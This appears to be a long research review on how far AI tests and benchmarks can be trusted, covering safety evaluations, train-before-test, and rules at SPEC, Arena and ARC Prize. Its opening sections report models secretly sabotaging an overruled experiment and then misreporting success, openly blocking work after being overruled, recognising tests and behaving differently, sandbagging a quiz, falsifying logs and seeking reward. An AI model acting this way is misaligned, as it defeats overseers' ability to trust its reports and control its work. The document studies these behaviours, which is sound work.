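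New scenarios can reveal faults that a familiar test misses. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put twelve models in a fictional AI laboratory. Each model played a research agent that had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, but the project lead had overruled the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros, let three hours of training go ahead, and reported success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked whether anything was missing from the report.

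Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the original blackmail, sabotage and framing tests, interfered in eight of 20 runs, though it always told the team. This is much less serious than secret sabotage, but an agent that blocks work without permission still overrides the people in charge. Lynch and colleagues had developed the scenario partly by looking for failures in Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these rates don't rank the models fairly or predict how they would behave in ordinary use. The twelve models did not include Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, so the results don't show how models trained on near-copies would have behaved.

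Small samples add to the uncertainty. A model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

A developer will therefore often have to act without knowing how broad a fault is. Treating a narrow fault as broad wastes some effort on extra training and tests, but the opposite mistake may put a model into use with a broad fault that the original scenarios no longer reveal. Unless there is good evidence that a fault is narrow, it is safer to keep the scenarios that revealed it out of training.

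### Faults that need a cue

A fault can also survive corrective training that didn't involve the test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned bad behaviour from a narrow source. Earlier work had found that a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. Developers had proposed remedies, including mixing good examples in with the bad ones and training on good examples afterwards.

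Both remedies seemed to work on the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, and GPT-4.1 gave bad answers to at most about 2%.

The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to write each answer inside Python code. When only 20% of the training mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o now gave bad answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. The questions had nothing to do with programming, but the format resembled the bad training examples.

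A similar experiment used recipes. The fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient and the others were harmless. When poisoned fish dishes made up a fifth of the training set, GPT-4o gave no bad answers to the standard questions. In one of these questions, the user was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were bad.

A larger standard test would not have found this. The researchers took 100 answers to each of eight questions, and finding no bad answers in 800 suggests a true rate below about 0.4% for questions like those. Collecting more answers to such questions would still give no information about fishing trips.

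Corrective training after the harmful training had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Afterwards, models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the code. A developer who used only the standard questions would have concluded that the corrective training had worked.

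A third remedy, inoculation prompting, gives the bad examples an instruction that presents the behaviour as acceptable, so that the model does not learn it as its normal conduct. It also prevented misbehaviour on the standard questions, but instructions worded like the original could bring the misbehaviour back, even when they meant the opposite.

These experiments used far more bad data than a careful developer would knowingly include. The remedies also often made bad answers rarer, even when the cue was present. But Kutasov and colleagues found a similar dependence on context in a production model, Sonnet 4. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, it behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They think the other names weakened the link to the character that safety training had shaped.

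A developer who knows where a fault came from can write tests that contain the cues likely to trigger it, such as a code template or the word "fish". Without that knowledge, the developer has to guess among all the possible cues.

### Models that recognise the test

Almost every safety test looks like a test, which gives the model a cue. In 2025 Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, trained models against scheming, the secret pursuit of aims that developers did not intend. The models learned to reason about written principles against covert action before they acted. Covert actions became much rarer, but did not disappear, in test scenarios unlike those in training.

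The trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the researchers found that this belief itself made covert actions less likely. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

This could distort a score even without any change in underlying conduct. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 20% of runs, its measured rate is

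$$0.8\times10\%+0.2\times1\%=8.2\%.$$

If training raises the share of runs in which the model suspects a test to 80%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls to 2.8%. In real use, where the model seldom suspects a test, it would still misbehave nearly 10% of the time.

Training aimed at capabilities can also make a model more aware that it is being tested. OpenAI reviewed o3's training and found that this awareness grew during reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. On tests of alignment (how well a model's conduct matches its developers' intentions), the share of runs in which o3 mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over that training, which used no alignment scenarios.

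OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for the broader habit of reasoning about graders or oversight that are not part of the situation described. In one scenario, o3 had to submit answers to a safety board, and its reasoning considered whether a hidden evaluation would detect changes to those answers. LatchBio found similar reasoning about graders in Kimi K3's biology work.

OpenAI then compared o3 at the end of that stage with the released version, which had gone through the company's usual alignment training. On an impossible coding task that tempts the model to claim success, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3% of runs. It rose on one other test and fell on another.

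| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misconduct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately doing badly on a quiz to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The model may have improved on the log test because it learned to be honest for good reasons, or it may still have been thinking about oversight without writing those thoughts down. OpenAI says it can't yet tell which. Training a model not to write such thoughts could make it even harder to tell, because this would remove the evidence while perhaps leaving the model's habit of thinking about oversight.

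A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In the fictional laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro said in 12 of 20 runs that the situation might be an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to be meaningful. A model may also recognise a test but guess wrongly what the grader will reward. OpenAI describes models that recognised an alignment test but concluded that following dangerous instructions would earn the reward.

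### More varied training

If a model learns too narrowly from a few scenarios, an obvious remedy is to train it on many kinds. Kutasov and colleagues found some support for this. They took training conversations that contained harmful requests, varied the background instructions and added descriptions of tools. The model never needed the tools, and a person was always present, so the conversations still had little in common with the blackmail test. Even so, the model improved somewhat faster on the three tests than it did with the original conversations alone.

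Training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, also helped. In an experiment that started from a less thoroughly trained model, the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

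But varied training can also strengthen unwanted behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly.

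This could happen because a limited number of training attempts has to be divided among the environments. With 10,000 attempts and ten environments, the model gets 1,000 attempts at each, enough to learn a good deal about the task itself. With 1,000 environments, it gets only ten attempts at each. Skills that apply to a single environment then get little practice, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards can be useful in all 10,000 attempts.

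Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. Suppose a model could cheat on a programming task by writing the expected test results into its code. If it refrains only because a grader would probably catch it, it is seeking reward but not hacking. A test would record good behaviour, but the same model might cheat in real use if it thought nobody was checking.

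The evidence that current training produces reward-seekers is mixed. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of o3 from different stages of one training run. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the same method to the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. One project on one model can't overturn the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking.

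A principle such as "don't deceive the people you work for" is also useful in many environments, so varied training should strengthen it too, provided that honest behaviour earns at least as much reward as guessing what the grader wants. The prediction therefore doesn't justify going back to a few near-copies. But if graders can be fooled, adding more environments gives the model more practice at fooling them. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

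## Can models that trained for a test still be compared fairly?

If outsiders can train the models themselves, they can compare them fairly by first giving every model the same training for the test. This comparison shows how good each model can become with preparation, which may differ from how good it is when a customer buys it.

Tuning on the test set hardly changes how models rank when every developer does it, but training on the test task can change the ranking considerably because some developers do far more of it than others.

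### Newer models against older ones

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured this effect on 56 open base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models into older and newer groups at November 2023, when developers were starting to report this kind of training, and compared the groups on MMLU's exam questions and GSM8K's school arithmetic.

A newer model may score higher only because its developer spent more computing power on it. The researchers therefore estimated each model's pretraining compute $C$, the number of arithmetic operations, as six times its parameters times its training tokens. They fitted accuracy $A$ to

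$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\varepsilon.$$

$r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute at the rate $\alpha$, but only above a threshold $c_e$. $N$ is 1 for models from after the cut-off and 0 for the rest, so $\theta$ is the average lead of a newer model over an older one with the same compute.

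The newer models led the older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained all 56 models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. After this training, the two groups differed by half a point on each test, which is not statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the practice, presumably because the newer ones had already had plenty of it.

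The researchers also created such a lead themselves by training copies of the older models on the practice material. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. The lead disappeared when the researchers trained both groups further.

After the practice, models with more compute still scored higher, and compute predicted accuracy more closely than before. But many models changed rank. On GSM8K, they moved by 7.7 places on average, and one moved by 21.

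Newer models can still be an improvement, because the result compares models with equal training compute. Llama 3 8B took about as much compute to train as Llama 2 70B because Meta trained it on far more text. The two perform about equally well, but Llama 3 8B has roughly a ninth of the parameters and is much cheaper to run.

### Knowing the answer and choosing the letter

Newer models might have scored higher because they had memorised test answers. To check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the form of two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. ARC Challenge is a set of school science questions, unrelated to the grid puzzles also called ARC. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible continuation of a text.

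The usual software for these two benchmarks gives the model each question without a list of options. It calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. MMLU prompts normally list the options as A to D, and the model has to answer with a letter. A model can have learned the answer and still fail to give the right letter, and small models in particular tend to choose A too often.

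The table gives the size of the gap between newer and older models, in points.

| Benchmark | Scored by probability | As multiple choice | As multiple choice, after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

The questions and answers were the same in every column, so memorised answers should have helped the newer models in the first column too. The newer models led only when they had to choose a letter, which is strong evidence that they were more used to the format but did not know more.

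There was no such check for GSM8K, where the lead was largest. A model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems may well learn some mathematics. The disappearance of the 19-point lead therefore shows that anyone with the training data could reproduce it, but doesn't rule out that it reflected real skill.

Using new questions doesn't make the comparison fair. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, chose GPQA and MuSR for a new leaderboard in 2024 partly because it thought models had not seen their questions. Newer models outscored older ones on both by about 1.5 points, but giving all the models the same multiple-choice training removed the lead.

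### The same training for everyone

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training a model for a test to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. Train-before-test similarly gives every model the preparation that some have already had.

The models in that study are old, the latest dating from June 2024. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied the procedure to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. These models were somewhat newer on the whole, but all came out before 2025 and none had more than 14 billion parameters.

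For each benchmark, the researchers trained every model on up to 50,000 of the official training questions, adjusting only a small set of added weights. They tried three learning rates, kept the version that did best on a validation set, and scored it on the test. The study produced 1,464 trained models.

They then asked whether two benchmarks put the models in the same order. Their measure, Kendall's $\tau$, looks at every pair of models:

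$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

The agreement score is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Its average across all 276 pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 before training to 0.76 after it, and the score improved for 274 of them. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs, so two typical benchmarks ordered roughly 440 pairs of models differently before training and about 220 after it. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

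One result is evidence against the possibility that the training itself created this agreement, for example by favouring models that respond well to fine-tuning. Before giving the base models any extra training, the researchers measured how well each one predicted text written in 2025. The resulting ranking agreed closely with the later benchmark rankings, with an average $\tau$ of 0.78. For models whose developers had already trained them to follow instructions, the figure was only 0.51.

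After models received equal training, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in their scores, up from 70% before. Models with more pretraining compute scored higher on this factor. This makes it less likely that the general factor Epoch AI found in ordinary scores comes only from companies training for all the popular tests at once.

Much of the agreement, however, comes from comparing large models with small ones, which almost any test can distinguish. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, $\tau$ rose only from 0.19 to 0.28, so two benchmarks still disagreed about which model was better in more than a third of the pairs. For models with 9 to 10 billion, it rose from 0.15 to 0.43. Someone choosing between closely matched models therefore can't rely on a single benchmark, even after equal training. The researchers also left out five benchmarks because training failed to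 help more than a fifth of the models, which may make the method look somewhat better than it is.

### Practising on the test without its answers

Many benchmarks have no training questions, so Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, use the test questions themselves. They first use reinforcement learning to train the model on one question with a known answer, until it has learned to give the kind of response the test requires. They then train it on the test questions using test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), in which the model answers each question 32 times and is rewarded when an answer matches its most common one.

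The second stage strengthens the answers the model already tends to give, so it can reinforce a wrong one. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage for one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a benchmark of hospital cases, the model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. It received nearly full reward because the responses agreed with each other, although its accuracy was 25%. Practice on a single solved case beforehand prevented this.

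With both stages, the correlation between rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Because the models practise on the test questions, Wang and Heckel also checked for overfitting. They trained models on 250 questions from MATH-500 and tested them on the other 250, and the scores on the two halves were very close.

Wang and Heckel's comparison included models that other researchers had trained for mathematical reasoning. Those researchers had reported that their variants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the original by 27 points on average. After Wang and Heckel gave all the models the same two-stage training, the gap almost disappeared. On MATH-500, a Llama model scored 0.6% and its fine-tuned variant 50.0% before this training, and 40.5% and 46.3% after it. The earlier figures came from other teams' papers, so differences in how the teams ran the tests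 may account for part of the change.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But their procedure is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training that produced several of the variants. If two models perform equally well after both have had such training, the training may still have improved both models' reasoning. It is safer to conclude that a few hours of such training could give the original model whatever most of the variants had gained. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a much stronger model's solutions and kept its lead.

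The method also raised scores on the hospital cases, where a model reads a patient's history and test results and names the illness. MedGemma-3-4B rose from 69.4% to 86%, and two small Qwen3 models reached about the accuracy of human doctors. But the models received all the information at once, whereas a doctor has to decide which tests to order. Wang and Heckel have not yet tried the version of the benchmark that includes those decisions.

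### What a buyer needs to know

Scores measured after equal training don't describe the model that a customer gets. Suppose model A scores 80% as sold and 83% after equal training, while model B scores 70% as sold and 88% after equal training. A law firm that will use the model unchanged should buy A, even if the two developers prepared unequally for the test. A company that plans to train the model on its own documents should probably start from B. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt call the score after training a model's potential and recommend reporting it alongside the ordinary score.

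| Score | Question it answers | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| As sold | How well does the model do this task now, with whatever preparation its developer gave it? | A customer who will use it unchanged |
| After equal training | How well could it do the task with the same preparation as its rivals? | A company choosing a model to train further, or a researcher comparing ways of building models |

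Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt argue that even a customer can't rely on ordinary scores, because benchmarks for the same skill often rank models differently and no benchmark matches the customer's work exactly. This is a good reason for customers to test models on their own cases, but a weaker reason to prefer scores measured after equal training, because that training removes differences in preparation that a customer would benefit from.

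Equal training also takes a lot of computing time. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of processor time to train their models and 400 to test them. Wang and Heckel's method is faster. For one small model on GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, while training on a large set of solved problems took 32 times as long. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt reply that testers could use fewer benchmarks, because models rank similarly on different ones. But this is much less true of models of similar size, so the saving is doubtful for them.

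The choice of training data can affect scores as much as the choice of model. Wang and Heckel trained one model on four sets of 1,000 solved problems, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16%. With their own method, accuracy varied by less than 1% with the choice of the first question, though replacing one question is a much smaller change than replacing a whole data set.

Equal training removes only part of the unfair advantage when the practice material doesn't match the test. MMLU Pro offers ten options per question, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' practice questions mostly had four, and equal training reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 points to 2.4. When the researchers cut the test questions to four options as well, training reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6.

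The most serious obstacle is that outsiders can't train many of the models people most want to compare. Some companies sell access to a model without making it easy to fine-tune, and Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt can only urge them to change this. Neither follow-up tested the procedure on agents. Majority voting doesn't suit programming, because two correct programs may look different. A fair comparison of agents would also have to equalise the work that went into each harness.

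Testers can still prepare a closed model a little by putting solved examples in the prompt. In the study of 61 models, five examples raised the average agreement between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.61, more than a third of the improvement from training. But this is only a partial remedy, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the leads of 7 and 19 points even after giving every model five examples.

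### Reporting what the model has seen

Outsiders who can't train a model can at least ask what its developer trained it on. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, reviewed 30 models whose developers had published scores on public benchmarks. The developers of only nine had published enough information to judge how much of the test data was also in the training data. Four of these models had open training data. For the other five, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, the developers had published an analysis of the overlap or a description of how they filtered it out. This was a low standard, since the reviewers did not assess the quality of the methods.

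Disclosure has not improved since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests. Even IBM, which scored 95 out of 100 overall, fell short. The 13 included OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer, which had all passed the earlier review with older models, though the two reviews may have applied different standards.

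Good reporting would help most when test questions have been copied into the training data. OpenAI reported a strong result for GPT-4 on Codeforces programming problems and said there was no contamination. Outsiders then found that the model solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems they tried and none of the more recent ones. If OpenAI had reported how much the test overlapped with the training data, readers could have been wary of the result from the start. Publishing the training data is even better, because anyone can search it for any test. Outsiders found the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's data this way.

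A single overlap figure can also be misleading, because the usual string matching misses paraphrases and counts harmless matches, such as the letters of the alphabet in order. Developers use different methods, so their figures are hard to compare. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues proposed a common procedure, and Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but most developers had no incentive to adopt it.

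Even a perfect search of the training data for test questions would not reveal training on the test task. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) describes an unusually thorough audit that compared about six million training and validation examples with the evaluation questions by wording and by meaning. By design, the audit did not cover practice on related tasks, so a developer could pass one like it after training a model on 600,000 problems similar to those in GSM8K. To explain a 19-point lead, readers would also need to know how much of this practice each model had.

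## Where do benchmark rules draw the line?

Benchmark rules usually let developers prepare for a test, but they set different limits. SPEC, which publishes standard tests for computer processors, bars optimisations that help only the benchmark. Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, removes a model scored before release if the version released to customers differs. ARC Prize, which runs a competition using ARC's coloured-grid puzzles, acts against anyone who targets its hidden questions.

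### Optimisations that help other programs

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is an industry group whose CPU 2017 benchmark has 43 programs. Testers compile and run these programs on their own machines. A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions for a particular processor, and a better compiler makes the program run faster. Testers receive all the source code, so compiler developers can study the whole test before they start work.

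SPEC accepts that vendors will optimise for its benchmarks, within limits. Under the 2017 rules, an optimisation must produce correct code and improve speed for "a class of programs larger than" the benchmark, and the vendor must recommend and support it for such programs. SPEC admits that it is sometimes hard to tell a legitimate optimisation that happens to help the benchmark from one that exclusively targets it.

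The rules also separate two degrees of tuning. For the "base" score, which every published result must include, the tester must use the same set of optimisations for a whole group of programs. For the optional "peak" score, the tester may choose different ones for each program. The base score is meant for a customer who cares about speed but won't spend time tuning each program.

In 2024 SPEC ruled that a version of Intel's compiler had broken the rule about wider benefit. The ruling concerned xalancbmk, a program that converts XML documents into web pages. SPEC wrote in a note on the affected results that the compiler sped up this program "using a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset", through a change with "narrow applicability". ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* reproduces the note. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600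 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that SPEC marked more than 2,600 results and stopped publishing new ones from that compiler version.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the results for the ten programs in the group, so a compiler that doubles the speed of one program raises the score by about 7% ($2^{1/10}\approx1.07$). A lead of that size can decide a comparison between two servers, even if the buyer has no need to convert XML documents. One of the marked results was for a Dell server, so the ruling also affected companies that had only used the compiler.

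SPEC has since made the rule more precise. Its rules for CPU 2026 ban "benchmark specials", methods so narrowly tuned to a SPEC program that they wouldn't reasonably apply to independently written software. A method counts as a special if it recognises a benchmark by name, contains pieces of its code, or depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark. SPEC clears it if it speeds up at least part of one independent, widely used program by more than 1.75%, comparing the medians of ten runs with the method on and ten with it off. If a method meets both tests or neither, SPEC considers other evidence, such as whether a community compiler project has adopted it.

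Testers may still try many compiler settings on the benchmark and keep the fastest, a practice SPEC calls "flag mining". This is test-set tuning, but the rules explicitly exempt it.

The threshold is low, since a method that doubles the speed of a benchmark could pass by making one other program 2% faster, a fiftieth of the gain. But SPEC at least asks for the method's effect on other work, which most AI comparisons don't measure. An engineer can measure this for a compiler by switching the method off, while the developer of a language model would have to train a second copy without the targeted data.

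### Llama 4 on the Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, collects its own test questions from the public. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena then estimates a strength $\pi_i$ for each model $i$ such that the probability of model $i$ beating model $j$ is

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

It reports the strengths on a scale where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes.

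In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, one of which, Maverick, scored very well on the Arena. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, researchers then found in Meta's fine print that the model on the Arena was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had "optimized for conversationality". The public could not get this version. LMArena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, responded that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. In LMArena's tests, the released model ranked well behind the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to AiNews' *Meta’s Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*.

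Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top". He added that the released version had no such tuning and that many benchmarks are easy to game (quoted in Willison, 2025). His remarks are evidence that targeted tuning works on the Arena. But Meta could have released the tuned version if it had thought that version better for its users.

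LMArena complained that readers could think the score of a model tuned for people's votes belonged to the model they could download. It did not object to the tuning itself. SPEC's rules also cover this confusion, because they require every component behind a published result to be available to customers.

### Twenty-seven private versions

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported a broader problem. The team analysed two million Arena votes on 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 versions privately before the Llama 4 release, and that a company could keep the best score and withdraw the rest. The team was led by researchers at Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena.

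Here too, the best version's score is partly luck, so the size of the inflation depends on how widely scores vary. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. In their small live experiment, two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

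LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected much of this. It pointed out that the researchers had chosen the simulation's variance arbitrarily and that this choice determined the result. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high on average.

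LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as new people vote. If the published score combines $k$ votes from before the selection with $m$ fresh ones, an initial inflation of $b$ shrinks to about

$$b\,\frac{k}{k+m}.$$

After 3,000 fresh votes, an inflation of 11 points falls to 5.5. This is a good answer to the charge that scores stay inflated, provided that the leaderboard keeps collecting votes on the model, but a weaker one for launch day, when the press reports the ranking.

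LMArena's reply about the identical copies was less convincing. It said, correctly, that their scores differed by no more than ordinary statistical noise, but a company that keeps the better of two scores benefits from that noise.

The two sides also disagreed about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some companies knew about the option. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that large companies submit more because they develop more models.

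### Training on the Arena's questions

Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In a sample of questions sent to Cohere's models, 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, so a company that trains on one month's questions will already have seen some of the next month's.

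To find out how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They compared each copy's answers with those of another model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. A separate language model picked the better answer. They also tested each copy on MMLU's exam questions.

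| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that training on Arena data produces highly specific gains. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed list with no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings match the Arena's very closely. That match may not hold for models trained on Arena data, since they may have learned to write answers that score well with the automatic judge in particular.

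MMLU is also a poor test of whether the gain is useful. Someone who wants clearer answers to everyday questions may well prefer the third model, even though it answers school chemistry questions no better than the first. A better test would have people who don't use the Arena vote on answers to their own questions. The experiment shows that the training did not add exam knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the answers became better or only more like the ones Arena voters reward.

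LMArena argues that a preference leaderboard should encourage companies to learn from voters. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said it is "a positive thing" if early tests and voting data help companies fit their models to what millions of people prefer, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is the case for deployment-targeted optimisation, and it is reasonable to the extent that Arena voters resemble a model's users and prefer what is good for them. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, released the same month, showed that people can prefer responses that serve them badly.

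The rules that followed deal mainly with mismatched models and inflated launch scores. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a company that wants a public score shortly before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can be retested. When a company has tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

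Companies may still test several versions privately and withdraw an unreleased one, and Arena still gives them conversation data to improve their models. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a limit, such as three versions at a time, and to publish every score permanently.

### ARC Prize and the tuned o3

ARC Prize publishes some of its puzzles for anyone to use and keeps others hidden. Its current policy puts no limit on the computing used to pretrain submitted systems. The only specific offence in the policy is "targeting our evaluation sets". ARC Prize may delete the results of anyone who does this and bar them from future tests.

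It also compares scores on public and hidden puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark, it accepts a submitted system's new score only if the two differ by no more than 3 percentage points. For the first version, whose public puzzles are easier, it allows a difference of up to 10 points. This check can catch a system that has memorised public answers, but not one that has practised on so many similar puzzles that it does equally well on both sets.

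The best-known dispute about such practice began in December 2024, when OpenAI entered a preview of its o3 model in ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that it scored 75.7% on the hidden puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. But OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles (about 300), and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training.

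The training was within the rules. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that the public training puzzles exist to demonstrate the format and the basic concepts that solvers need. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who now sits on ARC Prize's academic panel, objected that a solver "should not need much specific 'training'", either on such puzzles in general or on each one (quoted in Kowatek, *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*). Her objection would also apply to the test-time training that won ARC competitions. She proposed testing whether the system could use the same concepts outside ARC.

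Both sides have a point, because they were judging different claims. The score is good evidence that the preview could solve new ARC puzzles, since each hidden puzzle has its own rule and 300 public examples could not have supplied the answers. It is weaker evidence that the preview could adapt to any unfamiliar kind of task, because the format was familiar. The score also did not measure the o3 released in April 2025, which OpenAI later confirmed was a different model.

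### Two harnesses

ARC Prize has had to set rules for harnesses as well as training. Its third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, uses small games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. At first the official leaderboard excluded custom harnesses. One reason, according to The Decoder, was that Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness had been built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

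OpenAI objected to the official harness on different grounds in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record grew long. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's models keep their reasoning and summarise long conversations. With those two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that a comparison should use the settings customers use.

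ARC Prize now reports both conditions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it gives Astra's best score on the hidden games as 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, while the higher score is a better guide to what a customer can expect from the product. This resembles SPEC's base and peak scores, and it works only if people state which condition each score came from. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

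| Rules | Preparation they allow | What they treat as an offence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC CPU | Tuning compiler settings on the benchmark's own programs | An optimisation that helps only the benchmark | SPEC marks the result or won't publish it |
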